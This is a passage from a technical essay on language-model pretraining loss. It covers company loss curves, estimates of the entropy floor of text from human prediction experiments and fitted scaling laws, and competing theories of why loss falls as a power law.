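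Anthropic's flat stretch, the three Sonnets at 0.279, has a fairly ordinary explanation. All three are the company's middle-sized models, and their losses are so close that they may share a base model. They were also cheap to train. In a message reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, took less than 10²⁶ operations, and would have much bigger successors. A flat loss can also hide progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted Anthropic's test data better than Claude 3 Opus did, at a fifth of the price per token.

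Anthropic used different data, so its curve makes it less likely that OpenAI's test set alone produced the pattern. The curve is weaker evidence about the cause, because both companies turned to reinforcement learning in the same years and bought new generations of chips at about the same time. A change in spending could therefore have shaped both curves.

Anthropic's figures also bear on Marcus's explanation of recent progress. The base model of Mythos Preview, the model that prompted his article, had a clearly lower loss than the Sonnets of 2024 and 2025. Code interpreters and harnesses don't affect that loss, so pretraining had improved too. This doesn't show whether scale was responsible.

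### Loss by date and loss by compute

OpenAI and Anthropic plotted their losses against dates, not compute. Between one model and the next, a company may have changed the compute, data, architecture and training settings, and the charts can't separate the effects of these changes. The loss could have fallen because the company used much more compute with the same recipe, or because it found a better recipe that reaches a lower loss with no more compute.

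Both probably happened in 2026. In a footnote reported by Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes its steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to the automation of research. At Anthropic, better methods seem to have mattered more than larger training runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less. That figure is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding it in a single run. McCandlish's disclosure seems to strengthen Hooker's claim that compute is a poor guide to performance, even though pretraining itself has sped up.

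GPT-4.5 is the closest thing in the series to a test of the law, because OpenAI made it mainly by scaling up. Observers often guess that it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. By the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute should remove about 30% of the loss above the floor. The floor of this test set must be below 0.732, since a model has reached that loss. GPT-4 was therefore at least 0.178 above the floor, so the formula predicts a fall of at least 0.053, but the actual fall was 0.034.

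That shortfall could be an early sign of bending, but small changes in the assumptions could remove it. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 comes from different text, and an exponent of 0.09 or less would predict the fall that OpenAI measured. The tokenizer could also explain the shortfall, because GPT-4.5 used the newer one. If that tokenizer needs 4% fewer tokens for the same text, GPT-4.5's loss in GPT-4's units is 0.841. The fall is then 0.069, which roughly matches the prediction of at least 0.062 after the same correction to the upper limit on the floor.

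The series is better evidence about the entropy floor. By late 2025, losses on OpenAI's code had stayed around 0.9 for three years. Within another year, a model had a loss 0.17 lower on the same text. Unless the later models saw much more context, the earlier ones had not reached the floor, though an observer in late 2025 might well have concluded that they had. Explaining why their losses stayed around 0.9 would require knowing the size, data and compute of each training run, which OpenAI has not published.

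The next flat stretch in these charts may be deliberate. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to push loss below set levels until they can monitor their models better. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

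## How low can the loss go?

Nobody knows the entropy floor of any real body of text. Every loss measured on unseen text sets an upper limit on it, since no predictor can beat the floor on average, but no measurement sets a firm lower limit. Estimates come from experiments in which people predicted text and from curves fitted to model losses. These estimates are based on different texts and different amounts of context, and the fitted curves also depend on assumptions about models far larger than any that exist.

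### People as predictors

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the best-known early estimate in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He showed people a passage up to a certain point, asked them to guess the next symbol until they got it right, and counted the guesses. His alphabet had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space.

Such counts narrow down the entropy without fixing it. Suppose that the first guess is right 80% of the time, the second 10%, and the third and fourth 5% each. Two very different kinds of text would produce these counts:

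- At every position, four letters are possible, with probabilities of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The entropy is 1.02 bits per letter.
- At 70% of positions only one letter is possible, at 10% two letters are equally likely, and at 20% four letters are equally likely. The entropy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 bits per letter.

These texts produce the same counts, so the entropy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.02 bits. With 100 letters of context, Shannon's calculation gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. The lower figure assumes that the guesser always names the most likely remaining letter first. People sometimes guess in the wrong order, which can push the calculated minimum above the true entropy.

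Thomas Cover and Roger King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, asked people to bet on the next letter. Players divided all their money among 27 symbols and received 27 times whatever they staked on the right one, so staking a share q on it multiplied their money by 27q. A player's average loss in bits per letter is log₂ 27, or 4.75, minus the base-2 logarithm of the typical growth per letter. Cover and King found a loss of roughly 1.3 bits, which corresponds to money growing about elevenfold with each letter. This is the same quantity as a language model's loss, so it includes the players' errors as well as the entropy of English.

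Those errors were probably large, because even tiny models now predict text about as well as people did. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested open models on web pages from August 2026. Their results imply a loss of about 1.28 bits per byte (a byte is nearly always one character in English text) for Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, and 0.70 for the 12-billion-parameter model in the same family. The comparison is rough because web pages differ from the prose that people guessed, and they include punctuation and capitals. Still, 1.3 bits seems to reflect the limits of human forecasters more than the randomness of English.

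### From nats per token to bits per character

Dividing a model's loss by 0.693 converts it from nats to bits, and dividing again by the average number of characters per token makes it comparable with these human estimates. On the web text that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used, the Pythia tokenizer produced one token for every 4.7 bytes. At that rate, Chinchilla's fitted floor of 1.69 nats per token is 1.69 / 0.693 / 4.7 = 0.52 bits per character. Chinchilla used a different tokenizer and different text, so the second decimal place means little.

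| Estimate | Original unit | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, guessing | 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King, gambling | about 1.3 bits per letter | about 1.3 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted floor | 1.69 nats per token | 0.52 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, fitted floor | 1.82 nats per token | 0.56 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, central floor | 0.317 nats per byte | 0.46 |
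| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, range of floors | 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte | 0.38 to 0.48 |

The floors from models all lie below Shannon's range. They are compatible with his figures, which are for 100 letters of context, because a language model can use thousands of words. The floor also depends on the text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for a collection of educational web pages, well above the one for their August 2026 pages.

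A new tokenizer changes the floor per token as well as the losses. If OpenAI's new tokenizer cut the number of tokens by 4%, a floor of 0.50 on the company's chart would become 0.52.

### Why fitted floors disagree

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues raised Chinchilla's floor by 0.13 nats. It also made the data term fall faster, with an exponent of about 0.37 instead of 0.28. The two changes go together, because a slow fall towards a low floor and a quick fall towards a higher one can look alike over the range of the experiments. Here are two invented curves:

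| Scale | Floor 1.70, exponent 0.20 | Floor 1.80, exponent 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.78 | 1.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.73 | 1.81 |

Between scales of 1 and 100, the curves differ by at most 0.017 nats, which is less than Kaplan's estimate of 0.02 for the random variation between runs. Averaging over many runs would reduce that noise, but a small systematic error in the training settings could still change which curve fits better.

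The choice of constants affects how much further the loss can fall. At Chinchilla's model size and amount of training data, the loss is 0.25 nats above the floor with the original constants and a little over 0.15 with the refitted ones.

Changing the formula can move the floor much further. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 transformers, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, on 2 to 128 billion tokens of public code. They fitted two formulas to the same losses. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.2193, while the Farseer law, a more flexible formula that Houyi Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, gave 0.0000008.

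The Farseer law lets the effect of data depend on the size of the model. In the fit by Luo and colleagues, it is

L(N, D) = exp(−0.0047 N^0.239 − 0.8188) + exp(62.8936 N^−0.0614 − 14.0414) × D^(−h)

where h = exp(−0.0209 N^0.1943 − 0.1826). The first term is the loss of a model with N parameters and unlimited data. It has no constant added to it, so it shrinks to zero as N grows.

The Farseer law predicted real runs better than the Chinchilla formula, with an average error of 0.82% on the 117 models, against 1.03%. Luo and colleagues then trained three more models with a larger compute budget of 5.36 × 10²¹ operations each. The Farseer law missed their losses by 0.1% to 1%, while the Chinchilla formula predicted losses that were 1.7% to 3.5% too high. The Chinchilla formula's floor for code may therefore be too high as well.

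This success is little evidence for a floor near zero. Even for a model of 3.8 billion parameters, the largest size in the fit, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 0.23 with unlimited data, while the Farseer law gives about 0.18. At much larger sizes, the Farseer fit becomes implausible. As N grows, h goes to zero, so D^(−h) goes to 1 for any D. An infinitely large model would then predict new code almost perfectly after training on any amount of data, however small. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on only 2 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 0.08, less than a third of the lowest loss in the three large runs. The formula works well near the model sizes and data amounts tested, but its limit at infinity is probably an artifact of its mathematical form.

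### Are long passages unique?

Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a floor near zero. A transformer with a window of 4,096 tokens predicts the last token from the 4,095 before it. A sequence that long almost never occurs twice, even in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so only one token follows it in the corpus. The empirical entropy of that token, calculated from the corpus alone, is therefore zero. They conclude that a formula with a limit at or near zero may suit transformers with long windows better.

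However, this describes only the sample, not the process that produced it. In a record of a trillion tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no run of 100 tosses occurs twice. Each run of 100 therefore has only one successor in the record, so the empirical entropy of the next toss, given the previous 100, is zero. But the entropy of a new toss is still 0.693 nats. A model that had memorised the record would predict every toss in it perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones.

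A scaling law for held-out text depends on how predictable that new text is. Luo and colleagues measured their losses on a private codebase of 6.3 million tokens, after checking that it did not overlap with the training data. The next token in that codebase can still be uncertain even if every passage in the training corpus is unique. If anything, unique training passages make prediction harder, because the model has no earlier occurrence to copy and must generalise from similar passages.

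The argument does explain why memorised text is useless for estimating the floor. A model can score below the true entropy on a page it has already seen. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose web pages from August 2026 to reduce this risk. A long context can also make real text more predictable, and the floor for code may well be low, but the uniqueness of long passages does not show that the floor is zero.

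### Randomness and permanent error in the same number

A perfect fit would still leave a deeper problem. At unlimited scale, the loss of a family of models approaches

fitted floor = entropy floor + error that the family never loses

Henighan and colleagues assumed that the second term was zero. The fit cannot test that assumption, because the loss curve has only one constant.

A small example shows how the two add up. Suppose a text consists of groups of three symbols, each either H or T. The first two are fair coin tosses. The third is H if the first two differ and T if they match. Only two symbols in three are random, so the entropy floor is 2 × 0.693 / 3 = 0.462 nats per symbol. Now take a family of models that give each earlier symbol a score and add the scores to predict the next symbol. The third symbol depends on the first two together, and neither helps alone. No sum of separate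 scores can express this, so the best such model always gives H and T equal probabilities. Its loss is 0.693 however many scores it uses and however much data it is trained on.

An analyst who knew only the losses would get a fitted floor of 0.693 nats. The architecture accounts for 0.231 nats of that, but the analyst might conclude that the text was purely a series of fair coin tosses. The analyst could discover the mistake if a different family of models reached a lower loss on the same text with the same context. If every family shared the limitation, the loss curves would not reveal it.

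*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable in other ways. More scale would not lower its loss, because the loss comes from the model never outputting Z and not from the randomness of the text.

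We can't find the entropy floor from a model's own confidence either. A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% turn up 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the average entropy of a calibrated model's predictions equals its loss, so that entropy includes whatever the model failed to learn as well as the floor. A program that ignored the context and always gave each word a probability equal to its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be far above the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also adjusted the predictions of 45 public models to improve calibration, and the loss fell by less than 0.34%, so good calibration is common.

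### What disagreement between models can reveal

The ensemble study by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, from November 2026, detects part of the error by comparing models with one another. An ensemble pools the predictions of several models into one. In the earlier example, a text continues with "tea" or "coffee" equally often. If one model gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, each has an average loss of 0.916 nats. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5, which lowers the loss to the entropy floor of 0.693 nats. The difference, 0.223 nats, is error that we can detect because the models disagree. If both models give "tea" 0.8, the average is still 0.8, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

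Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the reducible loss into a visible part, which pooling removes, and an invisible part, which it doesn't. The invisible part includes every error that the models share, such as one caused by their architecture. A pooled loss is therefore a tighter upper bound on the entropy floor than the models' average loss, but it can't show that the remaining loss is randomness.

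They measured the loss of 77 public models and 98 small models of their own on the same recent text. To measure the disagreement, they compared models that differed only in their random starting point, and models with different training recipes. Ten times as many parameters reduced the disagreement by about 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. It changed little with more training data after an early stage, or with more context beyond about 16 tokens. The invisible part seemed to shrink faster, by 32% to 53% for the same increase in parameters, so larger ensembles of larger models should expose a growing share of the error.

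The disagreement can be calculated without assuming a floor, because it is the difference between two measured losses. The invisible part is the pooled loss minus the floor, so it depends on the floor assumed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues name uncertainty about the floor as the most important limitation of their results. At some floors within their range, the visible share grows only slowly.

The range from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte is wide in practical terms. It equals about 0.35 nats per token, almost three times the gap between the two Chinchilla fits. Their figures imply a loss of about 0.42 nats per byte for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. That model could still improve by 0.16 nats per byte if the lowest floor is correct, 0.10 if the central one is, and 0.08, about half as much as with the lowest, if the highest is.

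The study also cannot rule out a permanent error in transformers. It describes the invisible part as a pure power law above the assumed floor, so any error that never shrank would end up in the floor.

### Uncertainty that more context would remove

Even the true entropy floor isn't fixed, because it depends on the information available to the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* divides the remaining uncertainty into a resolvable part, which relevant information would remove, and a subjective part, which nothing would remove.

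Suppose that a task has eight equally likely answers, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The prompt rules out four of them, which removes 1 bit. A document that the model has not seen would rule out two more and remove another bit. The choice between the last two is a matter of taste. The paper proves that, from the prompt alone, no model can recover more than the first bit, a third of the total, whatever its architecture or size. Adding the document to the prompt raises that limit to two thirds without changing the model.

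Code contains both parts. A model may be unable to predict a function's name because another file defines it, and adding that file to the context makes the name easy to predict. The choice between two equally good names for a new variable may remain unpredictable however many files the model reads. *Limits of Reliability* points out that many different token sequences can satisfy the same specification, so their entropy is above zero even when a test can decide whether the program works. This is another reason to doubt that the loss floor for code is near zero.

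As evidence for a subjective part, the paper compares the best scores on different benchmarks. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models had similar scores well below the maximum, while on the mathematics benchmarks where they had similar scores, those scores were near the maximum. This fits the theory only loosely, because judges who disagree or score inaccurately could also keep writing scores low, and a score for a whole answer is not a loss per token.

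In text that already exists, the uncertainty that more information could resolve is hard to separate from the rest. The writer did choose one word, and someone who knew the writer's notes, habits and mood might have predicted it. In practice, the resolvable part is limited to what somebody has recorded and can give to the model. If missing information of this kind caused a plateau, developers could end it by supplying the information, without changing the architecture or the training objective.

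### What the floor would mean for OpenAI's progress

OpenAI's chart shows how much an unknown floor matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the series as 13 base models measured on one fixed dataset. The text therefore has the same floor for all of them, provided that the tokenizer and the available context stay the same. The loss fell from 0.91 with GPT-4 to about 0.76 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Here is how that fall looks with two hypothetical floors:

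| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Share removed | Compute needed at Chinchilla's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 37% | about 19 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 58% | about 270 times |

The last column gives the increase in compute needed to remove the same share of the reducible loss, if that loss fell with an exponent of 0.154. That exponent comes from other text, and better training methods can substitute for compute, so neither figure is an estimate of how much compute OpenAI used. But they show that the same measured improvement of 0.15 nats could be a fairly modest step or a very large one.

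The height of the floor also affects how to interpret a future slowdown. Mint quotes OpenAI's expectation that, as the loss nears the floor, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The same fall in loss does remove a larger share of the reducible loss when the floor is closer. For OpenAI's newest internal model, at 0.732, a further fall of 0.03 nats would remove 13% of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.50, and 37% if it is 0.65. But loss figures alone are not enough to test whether removing a larger share makes a model much more intelligent.

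## Why does loss fall as a power law, and do the theories predict an end?

An explanation of why loss follows a power law might predict where the loss will stop falling, which a fitted curve cannot do. Several groups have derived the power law from simpler assumptions about text, networks, or both. The main theories all allow for an entropy floor, but they disagree about whether the loss could depart from the power law or stop falling before it reaches that floor, and about how much the architecture matters.

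### Skills learned in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a particular fact or continuing a numbered list. They also assume that a model has either learned a skill or not, and that models learn the most frequently used skills first.

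Suppose that the share of tokens that need the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive constant. A model with the first n skills still makes errors on every token that needs a later one. If each missing skill adds the same loss to the tokens that need it, the reducible loss is proportional to the sum of k^−(1+a) over all k above n. For large n, that sum is close to n^−a/a, so

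reducible loss ∝ n^−a

Each skill causes a small, sudden drop in loss, and thousands of such drops add up to a smooth curve.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N and the reducible loss falls as N^−a. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, ten times the data lets it learn skills that are ten times rarer. These are less than ten times further down the list, so the reducible loss falls more slowly with data, as D^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 0.5, ten times the parameters removes 68% of the reducible loss, and ten times the data removes 54%.

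Michaud and colleagues assume that the list of skills never ends. The table shows how the reducible loss changes if the list does end, or if the frequencies of the rare skills follow a different power law. It uses a = 0.5 for the common skills and scales the reducible loss so that it equals 1 after 100 skills on the endless list.

| Skills learned | Endless list | List ends at 100,000 | Frequencies fall faster after 10,000 (a = 1) | Frequencies fall more slowly after 10,000 (a = 0.25) |
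|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.950 | 1.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.416 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.112 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.063 |

In the last column, each tenfold increase in skills eventually removes only 44% of the reducible loss, compared with 68% on the endless list. Scaling would seem to be running out even though there was more left to learn, and neither the architecture nor the objective would be the cause.

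The loss alone would not show that the list of skills had ended. If the list were endless but no transformer could learn any skill after the 100,000th, the loss would fall by exactly the same amounts and then stop, 0.032 higher than if the list had ended there. A fitted floor can hide permanent error for the same reason.

In this model, architecture has a limited effect as long as every skill is learnable. An architecture that needs half as many parameters per skill reaches the same loss with half as many parameters in total, but the exponent of the power law doesn't change.

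Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task made up of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. Solving each puzzle meant determining whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell along a power law.

The evidence from language is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by assuming that most tokens need many skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how training on each would adjust the smallest model. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall as a power of their rank, with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with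 an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

That test cannot even distinguish between two fits of the same loss curve. The expected exponent of −1.08 comes from a fit without a floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) added a floor in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* and found that the loss exponent nearly doubled. The expected exponent for the group sizes would then be about −1.16, which also agrees with the measurement.

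The exponents for parameters and data provide a stricter check. If the parameter exponent is a, the data exponent should be a/(1+a), which is always smaller. Kaplan and colleagues instead measured a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for parameters (0.076). The printed Chinchilla constants are closer to the prediction, since 0.34 for parameters implies 0.25 for data, and the fitted value is 0.28. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, however, 0.35 for parameters implies 0.26 for data, and the fitted value is 0.37. The simple rules that connect skills to parameters and data are therefore probably wrong for real models. One likely reason, which Michaud and colleagues mention, is that their model doesn't account for larger networks learning more from the same data.

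### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, explain the power law without appealing to separate skills. They suppose that a network maps its inputs onto a smooth surface, or manifold, where nearby points need similar predictions. The surface's dimension, d, is the number of independent ways inputs can differ that matter for the prediction. A larger network divides the surface into smaller pieces and makes a simple approximation in each.

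Imagine approximating a hilly landscape with flat, tilted tiles. Halving the width of the tiles takes four times as many and reduces the typical height error to a quarter, so the squared error falls to a sixteenth. On a surface with d dimensions, the same improvement takes 2^d times as many tiles. If the number of tiles grows with the number of parameters,

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

The formula also applies to next-token prediction because, when a model's probabilities are nearly right, the divergence grows with the square of their error.

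More dimensions make scaling slower, but it should continue over a wider range of model sizes. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions. Halving the width of the pieces would then take 2^53, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, times as many parameters. Halving the loss would take almost 10,000 times as many.

Sharma and Kaplan discuss several ways the power law could end. With limited data, the network starts to overfit, and with noisy data, the loss levels off at the entropy. They also suggest that the surface might be very thin in some directions, like a pancake. A small network could ignore the thickness, but a very large one would have to model it to improve further. If the effective dimension rose from 12 to 24 at that point, the exponent would fall from 0.33 to 0.17, and the structure of the data would have caused a real bend in the scaling law.

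On this account, changing the architecture affects the exponent only if the new network represents the data with fewer dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan expected such differences to be small, partly because Kaplan's LSTMs and transformers had similar exponents over a wide range (the next section compares architectures further).

The theory worked well when Sharma and Kaplan controlled the dimension. They trained small "student" networks to imitate a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs, and the dimension they measured inside the students was close to 4 divided by the exponent. In a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, though, they measured more than 90 dimensions where the formula gives 53. The theory allows this, because the loss can fall faster than N^(−4/d) if the data has a simple structure. But that makes the prediction weak, since with 90 dimensions any exponent of 0.044 or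 more is consistent with the theory.

Subtracting a loss floor increases the mismatch, since Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 corresponds to only 12 dimensions. The dimension measured across tokens within a single passage was about 7, so one number may not describe the dimension of text. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues later extended the theory to the amount of training data, as Michaud and colleagues note, but it still assumes that text behaves like a smooth surface. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the explanation applies to sequences of discrete tokens.

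### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta and colleagues avoid this problem by working with tokens directly. They predict how fast loss falls with more data from two measurable properties of the text:

- The entropy of the next token falls towards its limit as n^−γ when the predictor can use the previous n tokens.
- The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^−β. (This β is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

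A correlation is useful only if the training data is large enough to distinguish it from chance. In a sample of D tokens, random fluctuations have a size of about 1/√D. A correlation of n^−β stands out from them only if n is below about D^(1/(2β)). This distance is the model's effective horizon, beyond which it can't yet learn anything from the context. If the model quickly makes good use of everything within the horizon, its remaining loss comes mostly from what lies beyond it. Putting the horizon into the entropy law gives

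reducible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. Ten times the data should therefore make the horizon 3.7 times as long and reduce the loss above the floor by 35%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94. They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each collection.

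| Text | Predicted exponent | Exponent from training, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

(Both measured intervals use the eight smallest datasets. On TinyStories the interval shifts down as the fit includes more data, and with all 12 sizes it is 0.149 to 0.175.)

No other theory discussed here has predicted an exponent for real text so closely without fitting anything to the loss curve. The prediction still depends on trained models, because long contexts recur too rarely to measure their entropy directly by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from how a model's loss falls as it sees more context. Several kinds of models gave nearly the same result, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer, so the estimate seems to reflect the text.

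A bigger concern is that the theory describes loss above the floor, but the exponents from training come from straight-line fits to the total loss, with no floor subtracted. The fits for γ also omit the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this omission can make an exponent less than half as large. The prediction agrees with the measurement, but both numbers might change if the floor were known.

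The formula suggests that scaling could change in two ways before the loss reaches the entropy floor. The loss stops falling in this way once the horizon reaches the end of the context window. The exponent would also change if correlations fell at a different rate over longer distances, as they do in WikiText beyond about 32 tokens. The experiments had a horizon of only a few tens of tokens, so they barely reached that point.

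If the horizon is 30 tokens and correlations continue to fall as they do in TinyStories, ten thousand times as much text would extend the horizon to about 5,600 tokens, far short of a 100,000-token window. By this rough estimate, the loss curve is more likely to bend because the correlations change than because the horizon reaches the length of the window.

Cagnetta and colleagues expect many deep architectures to share the same exponent and differ only in the power law's constant factor. Networks that learn slowly within their horizon, among which they include shallow networks, would have a smaller exponent. They also think an architecture could do better than transformers, since convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, do so on some artificial languages.

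### Power laws without power laws in the data

The skills model and Cagnetta's formula both start from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss needs one to fall as a power law by training two-layer transformers on random walks over about 8,000 points, connected at random by some 50,000 links. Each step followed one of the current point's links, chosen with equal probability, and each point counted as a token. All points have roughly similar numbers of links, and correlations along the walk fall exponentially, so the data contains no power law.

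The loss still followed a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A power law plus a constant fitted much better than an exponential curve plus a constant. If all skills are equally common, the skills model predicts instead that loss falls in a straight line as the network learns more skills, and stops falling once it has learned them all.

Simple statistics explains part of the result. One way to learn the walk is to count how often each point follows each other point. The errors in the estimated probabilities shrink as 1/√D, and the extra loss depends on the squares of those errors, so it falls as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. This holds regardless of how common the different transitions are. The transformers learned from data more slowly than this counting method.

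Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like real text. They started with sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from web pages. Next they used text generated by small transformers, and finally the web pages themselves. The results below are all from two-layer models trained in the same way.

| Training text | Approximate fitted floor, nats per token | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
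|---|---|---|---|
| Each token depends only on the previous one | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Both the data and the training setup affect the exponents, though the data doesn't need a power law of its own for loss to follow one. In another set of runs on the same web pages, two-layer models had a parameter exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.50. Those runs used longer contexts, larger batches, and a different rule for setting the initial weights and learning rates. Together, these changes shifted the parameter exponent far more than switching from text generated by a two-layer transformer to real pages did.

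Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that small models often fall short because they are hard to train, even when they could represent the right answer. With the best possible training method for every size, the power law in parameters might disappear. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) also derives a power law from the learning process. It assumes that networks must cross barriers to improve and that the barrier heights follow an exponential distribution, so the waiting times to cross them follow a power law.

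The random walks don't refute Cagnetta's account of language. The previous token contains everything useful for predicting the next step of a walk, so a longer horizon doesn't help, and all the reducible loss comes from imperfect learning within the horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this source of loss is minor in real text. A language model could have loss both from a limited horizon and from imperfect learning within it, and whichever loss shrinks more slowly would eventually set the exponent.

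### If the law belongs to the data

In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argues more broadly that any sufficiently flexible architecture will show a power law on large collections of natural text or images, because such data contains patterns at every level of detail. A few strong patterns explain most of the variation, and a long series of weaker ones explains the rest. Networks learn the strong patterns first, and larger networks learn more of the weaker ones. Architecture affects the exact exponent and constants, and a network that can't express important patterns may do worse than a power law.

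On a fixed dataset, the power law ends when the model has memorised everything. With endless new data from the same source, Millidge thinks it should in theory continue forever. He has since narrowed the claim about data, because text can contain events of every degree of rarity and still offer little to learn. For example, a record of tosses from many biased coins can include very rare outcomes, but a model needs to learn only one number for each coin. For the law to continue, rare patterns must keep adding information that helps prediction.

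He also names several things that can interrupt scaling while the data still contains patterns to learn. The objective may be too easy, as when a model only has to label words as nouns or verbs. The architecture may be unable to express a pattern, or the optimiser may become unstable or fail to learn weak patterns because the gradients are noisy. A developer may also run out of new data or computing power. He thinks next-token prediction is unlikely to be the obstacle, because learning any pattern that helps predict the text lowers the loss.

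Millidge presents his account as uncertain and not fully rigorous. Mathematicians can prove that linear networks learn strong patterns first, but he only conjectures that transformers do something similar. A plateau alone could hardly refute his account, because he could attribute it to one of many possible obstacles or to the data running out of structure. Testing the account requires measuring the structure of the data separately from the loss, as Cagnetta and colleagues did.

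### Disagreements and the scale of the tests

The theories disagree most about what a better architecture could do. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, it saves parameters without changing the exponent, while in Sharma and Kaplan's it could also raise the exponent by finding a simpler representation of the data. Cagnetta and colleagues expect little change in the exponent unless someone finds a new class of architecture.

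Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes more of the law to the network itself. In this account, one part of the loss falls in proportion to 1/width, because the network represents many more features than it has dimensions, and the features interfere with one another. Another part falls in proportion to 1/depth, because the layers mostly average out errors. A transformer's parameter count, N, grows roughly as the width squared times the depth. If both increase by the same factor, each part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3), close to Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.34. If only the width increases, the part that depends on depth remains, and the loss levels off above the entropy floor. Adding layers would end that plateau without changing the data or the objective.

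All the theories can produce plausible exponents, so a match with one scaling curve is weak evidence for any of them. The tests on language also used small models.

| Theory or study | Largest language models tested |
|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | 6.4 billion parameters for the loss curve, 19 million for the groups of skills |
| Sharma and Kaplan | 117 million parameters for the measured dimension |
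| Cagnetta and colleagues | GPT-2-style models of up to 600 million parameters, with a useful horizon of a few tens of tokens |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | Two and four layers, with contexts of 50 to 100 tokens |

The largest of these models has about one-eleventh as many parameters as Chinchilla, from 2022. It also didn't fit the power law of the six smaller ones, and Michaud and colleagues left it out when they measured the exponent. Developers now train on trillions of tokens with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more. Predictions about where the law ends at that scale depend on the rarest skills, the finest details of the data or correlations over thousands of tokens, none of which these experiments could measure.

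## Could the architecture be the limit?

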